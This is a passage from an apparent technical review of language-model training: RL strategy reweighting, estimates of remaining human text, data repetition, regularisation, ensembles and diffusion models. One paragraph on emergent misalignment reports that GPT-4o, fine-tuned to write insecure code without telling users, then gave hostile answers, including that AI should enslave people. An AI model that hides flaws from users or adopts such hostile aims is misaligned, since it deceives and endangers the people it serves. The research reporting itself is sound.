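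The researchers then built a mathematical model that separates two steps. Given a problem x, a language model first picks a strategy z, with probability π(z | x), and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that work on the practice problems more likely. The change spreads to another problem, x′, to the extent that the model represents the two problems similarly. With a single practice problem, the rule is:

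new π(z | x′) ∝ old π(z | x′) × [new π(z | x) / old π(z | x)]^c

The exponent c measures the similarity. If c is 0, practice on x has no effect on x′.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model can either reason at length or answer briefly, and only long reasoning solves the practice problem. RL raises the probability of long reasoning on that problem from 20% to 80%. Two other problems each have a similarity of 0.5 to it, and the model originally reasons at length on each 30% of the time. For each of these problems, the rule gives 0.3 × (0.8/0.2)^0.5 = 0.6 for long reasoning and 0.7 × (0.2/0.8)^0.5 = 0.35 for a brief answer. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 63% and 37%.

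If the model always carries out its strategy correctly, its success rate on a physics question that requires long reasoning rises from 30% to 63%. Its success rate on a request for a single tool command, where only the brief answer works, falls from 70% to 37%. The same change in habit causes both results, while the model's ability to carry out a strategy stays the same.

The rule can also explain why pass@N sometimes rises. Suppose training continues until the model reasons at length on 99.9% of its attempts at the practice problem. On a third problem, with the same similarity, the model originally reasoned at length only once in 1,000 attempts, and now does so about 6 times in 100. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 6% to 98%. The model has learned nothing new and is only using a rare strategy more often, so a higher pass@N is weaker evidence of a new ability than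 it seems.

A model can also lose a strategy during RL. One programming problem in the study asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first. After RL on mathematics and programming, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow, although its pass@1 on the whole set of problems that included this one had risen from 19.7% to 31.6%.

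The theory also suggests why SFT causes more damage. Suppose a model uses algebra on 30% of attempts at a practice problem, a diagram on 20% and a guess on 50%, and both algebra and the diagram work. In the theory's limiting case, RL removes the guesses and keeps the other two methods in their original proportions, giving 60% algebra and 40% diagrams. If a teacher's solution uses only algebra, SFT pushes the model towards algebra alone, so it may do badly on a task that needs a diagram. The teacher in these experiments was a Qwen model, so its solutions were probably more like the Qwen student's than Gemma's, which would explain why SFT damaged Gemma more.

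The theory is better at explaining results than predicting them. It assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can show that reweighting them would be enough to produce the observed changes, but not that RL never creates a new one. It also depends on how similar the tasks are, which nobody can yet measure in advance for a real model. The researchers therefore had to forecast scores up to update 350 from curves fitted to the first 200 updates. The forecasts were good for mathematics and less reliable for programming and planning.

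### What pretraining has to contain

If RL can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does, the model must be able to produce at least a few usable attempts after pretraining. Researchers can test this with small models and artificial tasks, because they then control all the training data.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* studies the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Most of the training examples give only the answer, but a few also show the steps. A model trained to predict this text usually answers immediately and does no better than guessing. Occasionally it writes out the steps first, which makes it more accurate, and RL makes it do this more often. The researchers prove that this works for a simplified model as long as the share of worked examples does not shrink exponentially as the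 strings get longer. A small share of worked examples can therefore be enough, but if there are none, RL has no step-by-step answers to reinforce.

Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue found something similar with artificial arithmetic problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). RL raised pass@128 on problems somewhat harder than those the model had mastered, but not on problems it could already solve. They also varied how much of the pretraining text presented the same arithmetic in a different kind of story. RL did not carry over to that kind of story when pretraining included none of it, but did when it made up about 1% of the text.

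These experiments help reconcile the results from larger models. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which base models are already good at, so RL could add little when the models had hundreds of attempts. BoxNet and the logic puzzles were rare enough to leave room for improvement, but the models could still solve some of them. RL can therefore reduce how many demonstrations a new skill requires, perhaps by a lot, but probably not to zero.

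### When conduct spreads

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour much more widely than its skills. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. GPT-4o could already write hostile answers, so training only had to make it more likely to do so. Drafting a contract or diagnosing an illness requires knowledge and methods that a model may lack, so this result is not evidence that skills spread as easily as dispositions.

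## How much human text is left to train on?

Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages of training, so a shortage of human text would affect it first. The best-known estimate is that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers will be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Published training set sizes are at most about a tenth of that total, but the companies with the most computing power usually don't publish theirs.

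### Counting the public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first made the estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), then heavily revised it for Epoch AI under the same title (2024).

The revised version starts by estimating the number of web pages in Google's index. The team chose 100 words, measured how common each was in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages. The team's median estimate was also 250 billion, with a range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

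An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total at 510 trillion. They also estimated a smaller and a larger stock for comparison.

| Stock of text | Tokens (trillions) | 95% range (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
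| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages and the basis of most open training sets. For the whole web, the team worked from the number of internet users rather than the number of pages. They estimated that users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled this figure to the number of users in each earlier year, and added up the years.

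Much of this text is of little use for training. The team concluded from filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. They then multiplied the total by up to five, because a model still learns something when it trains on the same text again.

If 20% of the 510 trillion tokens are usable, that leaves 102 trillion tokens of good text, and a threefold gain from repetition makes them equivalent to 306 trillion. The headline figure of 300 trillion, which has a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, therefore includes the estimated gain from training on the same text more than once, and is larger than the number of different tokens available.

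The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Its estimate of high-quality text was only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Villalobos and colleagues changed the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text can work better than hand-picked collections, and that repeating data in training does little harm. The first finding made the estimated stock about five times larger, and the second added another factor of two to five. These findings, rather than growth of the web, moved the forecast by four years, so the current dates could easily change again.

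### When training sets would catch up

To project demand, the team fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and found that training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 each year. If the largest had 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, which is more than the estimated stock.

Training sets can only grow this quickly if developers can afford the compute, so the team made a second projection from the expected growth of compute. With six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C operations needs this many tokens:

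D = √(20C / 6)

The forecast gives the two projections equal weight. Its median date for full use of human text is 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. A training run at that point would take about 5 × 10^28 operations and, by the formula, about 400 trillion tokens.

The dates are not very sensitive to the size of the stock. If demand grows 2.4-fold each year, doubling the stock delays full use by less than ten months, and a stock ten times larger delays it by about two and a half years. New writing also has little effect, because the team expects the indexed web to grow by at most 10% a year.

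### Overtraining

The forecast assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, but many developers, including Olmo 3's, use more to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Researchers call this overtraining. A model takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and a popular model may process trillions of tokens.

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1.2 × 10^24 training operations. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, they should train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. They could use the same compute to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The smaller model would have a slightly higher loss, but it would use a fifth as much compute to process each token. It would need five times as much training text and, at 500 tokens per parameter, would be overtrained by a factor of 25.

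In general, overtraining by some factor multiplies the text required by the square root of that factor. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers would use up the stock sooner if they overtrained their models, in 2027 with a factor of 5 and in 2025 with a factor of 100. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, by a factor of about 10. Developers usually overtrain their largest models less, because the extra training costs more.

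It is harder to say how overtrained the newest models are, because many use only some of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is 673 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per parameter overall. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it is unclear which ratio to compare with it.

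### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). That was well above the trend for the year. The trend would have put the largest training sets of 2026 at 58 trillion tokens, but the figures for that year are all smaller than Qwen3's. The largest is DeepSeek's 33 trillion, followed by 28.5 trillion in Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University's *GLM-5* (2026), 25 trillion in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), 17 trillion in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3* (2026).

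These numbers are not exactly comparable because each developer splits text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* notes that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of several other tokenizers. Training sets can also include repeated text and text written by models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for example, lists a collection of synthetic legal documents among Nvidia's pretraining data. Subtracting 33 trillion from the stock therefore does not give the amount of unused human text.

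The bigger problem is that the forecast is about the largest training runs, and the companies behind them disclose the least. OpenAI did not report the size of GPT-4's training set, and Google did not report the size of Gemini Ultra's. We can make a rough guess for a newer model from its compute. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If all of that had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have needed about 58 trillion tokens, which is on the trend. Using five times as many tokens per parameter would raise this to about 130 trillion. But some of the compute probably went into reinforcement learning, which would lower both numbers.

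The same figure is about a fiftieth of the 5 × 10^28 operations that the forecast associates with full use in 2028. To reach that level, OpenAI would have to increase its training compute about sevenfold in each of the next two years. Its compute has grown about ninefold a year on average since GPT-1 in 2018, but it started from a tiny base, and sustaining that rate gets more expensive every year.

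Some developers of downloadable models have also stopped reporting how much text they train on. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* found no total for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, MiniCPM5-2B or Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8. Even developers who report a total often leave out where the text came from. DeepSeek's report on V4 names no datasets or licence sources, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and DeepSeek mentions only public and licensed data. Testing the forecast properly would require knowing how many unique tokens of human text a company has collected, how often it repeats them, and how much good text it has left.

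There are few newer estimates of the stock of human text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens, in line with the earlier estimate of 130 trillion. It reports that the archive grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. Many of these must be new copies of old pages, since Villalobos and colleagues found only 75 billion unique addresses among the 250 billion pages in the archive in 2024.

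### Blocked, private and spoken text

Website owners can put public text off limits by listing the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within a year, sites had fully restricted about 5% of C4's tokens, and 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore the file, and blocking doesn't remove copies that companies already have, so the restrictions mostly reduce the supply of new text for developers who respect them.

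People may also write less in public. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, once received more than 200,000 new questions a month. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the number fell below 50,000 within two years of ChatGPT's release, as programmers took their questions to AI. The old answers are still online, but they will become less useful as software changes.

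New text is still becoming available. Zhipu's team collected new copies of public code and more web pages containing code, which gave them 28% more unique code tokens. Nvidia released 173 billion tokens of recent code from GitHub, the main site for sharing software, but that is only about half a percent of a 33-trillion-token training set.

Printed books are another source. 钛媒体, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in July 2026 that AI companies were buying old books in orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies. Books in a sample that Villalobos and colleagues examined averaged about 140,000 tokens, so a million different books would supply about 140 billion tokens. Buying books can improve the quality or coverage of a training set but adds little to its size.

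Private text is much more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and messaging apps about as many. Even with all of it, developers would use up the stock only about a year and a half later. Training on it would also seriously violate users' privacy, and no single developer could get it all, because it belongs to competing companies. Much of it is probably worse training material than ordinary web pages.

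Developers can also transcribe speech. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. If someone talked through all of it at 130 words a minute, the transcripts would contain 2 to 3 trillion tokens a year. Ten years of transcripts would roughly equal one current training set, before removing music, silence and duplicates. The pictures may contain more information than the speech. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's online video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, counting each second as 30 tokens, but it is unclear how much a language model can learn from it.

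Paying people to write is too expensive a way to get large amounts of text. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying makes more sense for small amounts of text that demonstrate a skill not found in text on the web.

### Shortages in particular languages

The amount of text also varies widely between languages. English accounts for nearly half of web content, Spanish for 6%, Japanese for 5% and Chinese for 1.3%, according to figures from the internet tracker W3Techs cited in *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (Stan, 2026). If Chinese also made up 1.3% of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens, there would be fewer than 7 trillion Chinese tokens, and perhaps 1.3 trillion after filtering.

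Nobody has a reliable count, so the true amount could be several times larger. Even for English, Villalobos and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 20% to 59% of the web. A lot of Chinese writing is also on apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which Stan reports don't share data with outside developers, so the apps' owners may have far more Chinese text than their competitors.

This has not stopped Chinese developers from building some of the best downloadable models, partly because a model can learn a lot from text in other languages. Developers elsewhere also rely on such text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean-oriented model whose planned pretraining text was 73% to 90% English, depending on the stage. Since scarce text hurts a model's knowledge of facts more than its grasp of methods, the shortage should matter most for knowledge recorded only in Chinese, such as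 the procedures of a local court. DeepSeek enlarged its multilingual text for V4 partly to capture rarer knowledge from different cultures.

Smaller languages have fewer sources of new training text. *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) reports that it was difficult to find any large source of free Finnish text that an existing Finnish model had not already been trained on.

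China's government is trying to increase the supply. On 8 June 2026 its National Data Administration published a draft plan for validated datasets by 2028 (Jiang, 2026, *The world faces an AI data crunch*). The plan covers fields such as manufacturing, healthcare, finance, education and scientific research, and includes images, audio and video as well as text. The datasets would mostly fill gaps in coverage, since industrial records are rarely on the public web. *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) reports a more optimistic view, that China can win a contest over data more easily than one over technology the United States restricts. This depends on the datasets being good and on developers getting access to them, and the plan is too new to judge either.

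### What happens when the stock is used up

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that Elon Musk's claim that AI companies have already exhausted all human data for training is the wrong way to think about the problem. In the forecast, "full use" means only that a single training run uses as much public text as the whole adjusted stock. Developers can train the next model on the same text, and people keep writing more.

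Developers can no longer increase fresh text in step with compute. By the formula above, a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times as much text. If the stock grows by 10% a year, it will take about 24 years to grow tenfold.

A developer who has run out of text can still make the model larger, but under the Chinchilla law this cannot fully make up for the missing text. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants for the law, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens with a matching 15 trillion parameters has an avoidable loss of about 0.023. Adding parameters without limit would lower this only to 0.011. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that larger models could deliver gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off. They expect developers to find other ways to continue, including synthetic data and methods that learn more from each token.

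## How much more can be learned from the same text?

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the old text again. Four epochs, or full passes over the dataset, are nearly as useful as one pass over four times as much text, but many more can make a model worse. Changing the training method can get more out of limited text, at least in small experiments, though the largest gains take a great deal of extra compute.

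### What repeated text is worth

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already includes a gain from repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured this gain by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of them had 8.7 billion parameters and processed about 178 billion tokens each. One made a single pass over its data, while the other made four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's validation loss was only 0.5% higher.

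The team then fitted a formula for the effective amount of data, D′, which is the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch. R* is a fitted constant of about 15 that describes how slowly repetition loses its value. For four epochs, R is 3, so D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7U.

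| Epochs | Equivalent epochs of new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

By this formula, four epochs on 102 trillion tokens of good web text would be worth about 380 trillion new tokens. Going from 16 epochs to 40 takes two and a half times as much compute but adds only about 40% to the effective data.

Training for a single epoch also leaves much of a small dataset's value unused. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by using larger models and more epochs. The best runs used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the most efficient one-epoch run, and about 7,000 times as much compute.

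### When repetition starts to hurt

According to the formula, extra epochs never make a model worse. In practice, a model that sees the same documents too often memorises their accidental details and gets worse at predicting new text, which researchers call overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their formula badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. The simplest version has one new constant, P:

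L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens in full, because the model learns from them. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repetitions and the number of parameters per unique token. In the team's standard training, P was about 0.023.

The researchers then used three scaling laws to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, and trained a model with each combination. The original Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new, gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff and colleagues' law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, with a perplexity of 19.3. The law with the overfitting penalty gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, with a perplexity of 17.7.

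That last recommendation came from a version of the penalty with four fitted constants, in which each additional epoch does more damage than the one before. With the published constants, the one-constant formula predicts almost the same loss for the 700-million and 2.2-billion models, 2.97 and 2.98. The measured losses were 3.02 and 2.88, and the four-constant version comes closer, predicting 3.05 and 2.92.

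Muennighoff and colleagues had advised nearly the opposite, which was to increase epochs slightly faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants Muennighoff and colleagues started from, which came from another group's models. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted those constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own one-epoch runs, the advice reversed. The estimate of 15 for R* is also uncertain. Fitting R* to Lovelace and colleagues' runs gives about 8, which would mean that even endless repetition helps no more than about 9 epochs' worth of new text.

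Studies also disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, show that the answer depends on whether the dataset grows with the model. When they trained models on the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed at about 4.

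Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeated token by comparing runs on repeated text with runs on new text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as a new one. But for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a new token after only four or five epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula would put it at 88% after five. With 300 tokens per parameter, the average fell to half after about ten epochs. These may be low estimates, because the models were small and trained without the usual protection against overfitting.

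The order and kind of text also matter. Repeating each part of the dataset several times in a row was much worse than going through the whole dataset repeatedly. With 200 million unique tokens, a model trained on code was clearly overfitting by 16 epochs, while one trained on books was not.

### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

Repetition does less harm if training makes it harder for the model to memorise. Researchers call methods that do this regularisation. One of the simplest is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step:

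new θ = (1 − ηλ) × old θ − η × (the usual update)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Developers usually set λ to 0.1. If η is 0.001, a parameter that received no other updates would lose about 10% of its value over 1,000 steps. With λ at 3.2, it would lose 96%. A parameter can then stay large only if updates from the training text keep moving it away from zero. A pattern found in many documents will produce these repeated updates, but a detail from a single document usually won't.

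Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how low the loss could go with 200 million unique tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when they chose the best number of epochs for each. Once they tuned the weight decay, the loss kept falling as models got larger. The best value for the largest model was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual setting.

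Lovelace and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut their overfitting constant by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. Setting λ to 1 gave a higher loss when models saw each token only once, so it helps only if the developer repeats the text enough. With 250 million unique tokens and their largest compute budget for that dataset, the higher λ reduced perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

Kim and colleagues got a larger gain from ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The models have the same design and training text, but they start from different random parameters and process the text in a different order, so they make partly different mistakes.

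Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 to the correct next word, and each assigns the rest to the same wrong word. Their losses average 0.65. Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling gives the correct word a probability of 0.68, for a loss of 0.39. The first model alone would have done better on this word, but nobody knows in advance which model will do best. In the experiment, three 300-million-parameter models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

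The team reported the results as data efficiency, which is how many times more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Data efficiency |
|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size (estimate) | 2.29 |
| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 |
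| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (estimate) | 5.17 |

The headline figure of 5.17 is therefore the estimated limit for an ensemble that nobody could train. The best ensemble the team trained achieved 3.75.

An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much computation to run as a single model. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used distillation. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this and the original text. Without distillation, the best single model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had 3.32. The new model reached 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the computation to run.

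They also tried ensembling when further training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. The team reports this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but part of it came from better settings that the 73-billion-token model did not use. Updating the parameters after smaller amounts of text alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

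### Random masking and diffusion models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token. During training, a program hides a random selection of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. An ordinary model predicts the same 100 tokens in the same order each time it trains on a 100-token passage. A diffusion model can train on that passage with any of 2^100 different selections hidden, so repeating the text rarely repeats the exact exercise.

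*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion models overtake ordinary autoregressive ones when both train repeatedly on limited text with enough compute. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters did about as well after training on 500 million unique tokens as an ordinary model did after training on 1.5 billion tokens. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model scored higher on programming tests. When new text was plentiful, ordinary models did better for the same compute.

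Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to the ordinary models' training helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models. However, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match or beat them with enough regularisation.

Later results support the second view. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two kinds of model on 100 million unique tokens, using both the usual weight decay and much stronger weight decay.

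| Model with 257 million parameters | Loss with usual weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model clearly did better. Strong weight decay helped both models but helped the ordinary one much more, which removed the gap. The 0.06 difference in the last column does not show that diffusion is worse, because researchers can calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss. The team found similar results with 140 million and 664 million parameters. They did not repeat the 10-billion-token Python experiment, so diffusion could still have an advantage at that scale.

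Xu and colleagues then added random masking to ordinary models. At each step, the model predicts the next token once from the normal text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden, and training reduces a weighted sum of the two losses. Masking helped even with strong weight decay. The loss fell by about 0.006 in a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 in one with 1.4 billion. The team estimates that, with 200 million to 400 million unique tokens, masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

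The benefit for actual tasks is less clear. The largest gain was on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing would give about 50%, so we can infer little from these scores about how well either model could read.

These data-efficiency figures cannot simply be multiplied together. The threefold advantage of diffusion models was measured against ordinary models with weak regularisation, so a developer who already uses strong weight decay has most of that gain. The 1.3-fold gain from masking is in addition to the gain from strong weight decay.

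To estimate it, Xu and colleagues needed another scaling law. In the Chinchilla law, adding text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. In their experiments, larger models gained more from extra text, presumably because small ones could not absorb much of it. Their law, SoftQ, combines the two limits:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

SoftQ builds on Michaud and colleagues' quanta model, in which either a language model's size or its data limits how many skills it learns. SoftQ's constant ρ describes how sharply one limit takes over from the other. When fitted to models trained on up to 300 million unique tokens, SoftQ predicted the losses of models trained on 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for a refitted Chinchilla law.

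### Repeating only the scarce text

Developers usually run short of some kinds of text before others. They may have plenty of English web pages but too little German or advanced mathematics, so they repeat only the scarce part. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 2,000 training runs for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. Some runs mixed 50 million unique tokens of German with an unlimited supply of English. If German makes up 10% of a 10-billion-token run, the model trains on each German token 20 times.

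The best number of repetitions rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, far more than the four usually advised. The team thinks this is because the steady supply of new English text keeps the model from overfitting to the German. Larger models started to overfit sooner, but reached a lower loss on German before they did.

A developer who needs more high-quality text can sometimes get it by filtering less strictly. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the best 1% of a web collection (26 million tokens) with repeating a larger selection from the best 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the broader selection gave a lower loss, 2.33 compared with 2.80.

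Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found lower limits. The best number of repetitions was about five for mathematics and smaller for code, medical text and Wikipedia. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number rose slightly in larger models. This suggests a developer can test repetition on a small model and safely use the same number on a larger one, provided both train on the same number of tokens per parameter.

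Li and colleagues found that models could repeat a subject more often if they had a lower loss on it. Chai and Xiong found something close to the opposite, as repetition did the most harm on code, their most predictable source. But Li and colleagues studied only four subjects and mixed each with web text, while Chai and Xiong trained on one source at a time. There is no reliable general rule yet for how often a developer can repeat a given subject.

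Small tests can also be misleading if they don't reproduce the repetition in the final run. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and plans to make it 10% of a 16-billion-token run. The model will train on that text 16 times. In a 1-billion-token trial with the same mixture, it would train on the text only once, so the trial could not show any harm from repetition.

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested a simple solution, shrinking the scarce dataset by the same factor as the training run. They were looking for the best share of web text to mix with Wikipedia articles for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. A trial a sixteenth as long as the full run missed the best share by 85 percentage points. Cutting the Wikipedia text to a sixteenth as well reduced the error to 10 points.

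### How people compare

A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. The 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4 are equivalent to roughly 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many. That ratio overstates the difference in learning efficiency, because the model can answer questions about far more subjects and in far more languages than a teenager can. Children also learn by seeing what people are talking about and by trying things out and getting responses, and evolution may have prepared their brains for language.

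The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, makes the comparison between models and children fairer. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. In some of the tests, the model must choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The organisers reported that the best entries in 2023 outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. A model can learn a lot of grammar without web-scale text, though a 13-year-old can do much more with language than pass such tests.

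The best entry in 2024 learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words, which fits the later evidence that masking helps when text is scarce. Entries that used more compute generally did better. Some of that compute went into repeating the text many times, which is not how children learn, and for 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. No 2024 entry in the text-and-image category beat the organisers' own models. Pictures alone may therefore not explain why children need so few words, although captioned images are a poor substitute for a child's experience of the world.

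Children can learn language from 100 million words, but that doesn't show that any current training method can get close to what they achieve. A fivefold improvement is small compared with the difference in how many words children and language models learn from.

### From small experiments to large models

Most of these experiments used fewer than a billion unique tokens. For models trained from scratch, Kim and colleagues mainly used 200 million and never more than 1.6 billion. Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million. DeepSeek-V4's training set is about 165,000 times the size of Kim and colleagues' main one.

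Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist, partly because the estimated data efficiency was above five at every size they tested. They fitted the curve L = E + A/D^α to each method's results, where L is the loss and D is the number of unique tokens. If two methods differ only in A, the better one saves the same proportion of text at every scale. The fitted values of α (0.23 to 0.24) and E (1.89 to 1.96) were close across methods.

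But a small difference in E matters more as the dataset grows. If we extend the curve for the standard method to 33 trillion tokens, the loss that better training could still remove is only about 0.11. If E were 0.07 higher for the improved method, it would have no advantage left by that point. The measurements are not precise enough to rule out a difference that large.

The largest gains also came from models with far more parameters per token than developers now use. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens has seven parameters per token, whereas DeepSeek-V4 has about one for every 21 tokens. At seven parameters per token, a model trained on 33 trillion tokens would need 231 trillion parameters. Training five such models for eight epochs each would take about 2 × 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra.

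Predicting the effect of a few epochs requires much less extrapolation. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the harm from repetition depended on the number of parameters per unique token, and not separately on the model's size. If this holds for much larger models, four epochs should remain nearly as good as new text for a model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. One of the largest direct tests so far fits this prediction. In it, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters four times on the same 44 billion tokens.

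## Can text written by models extend a training set?

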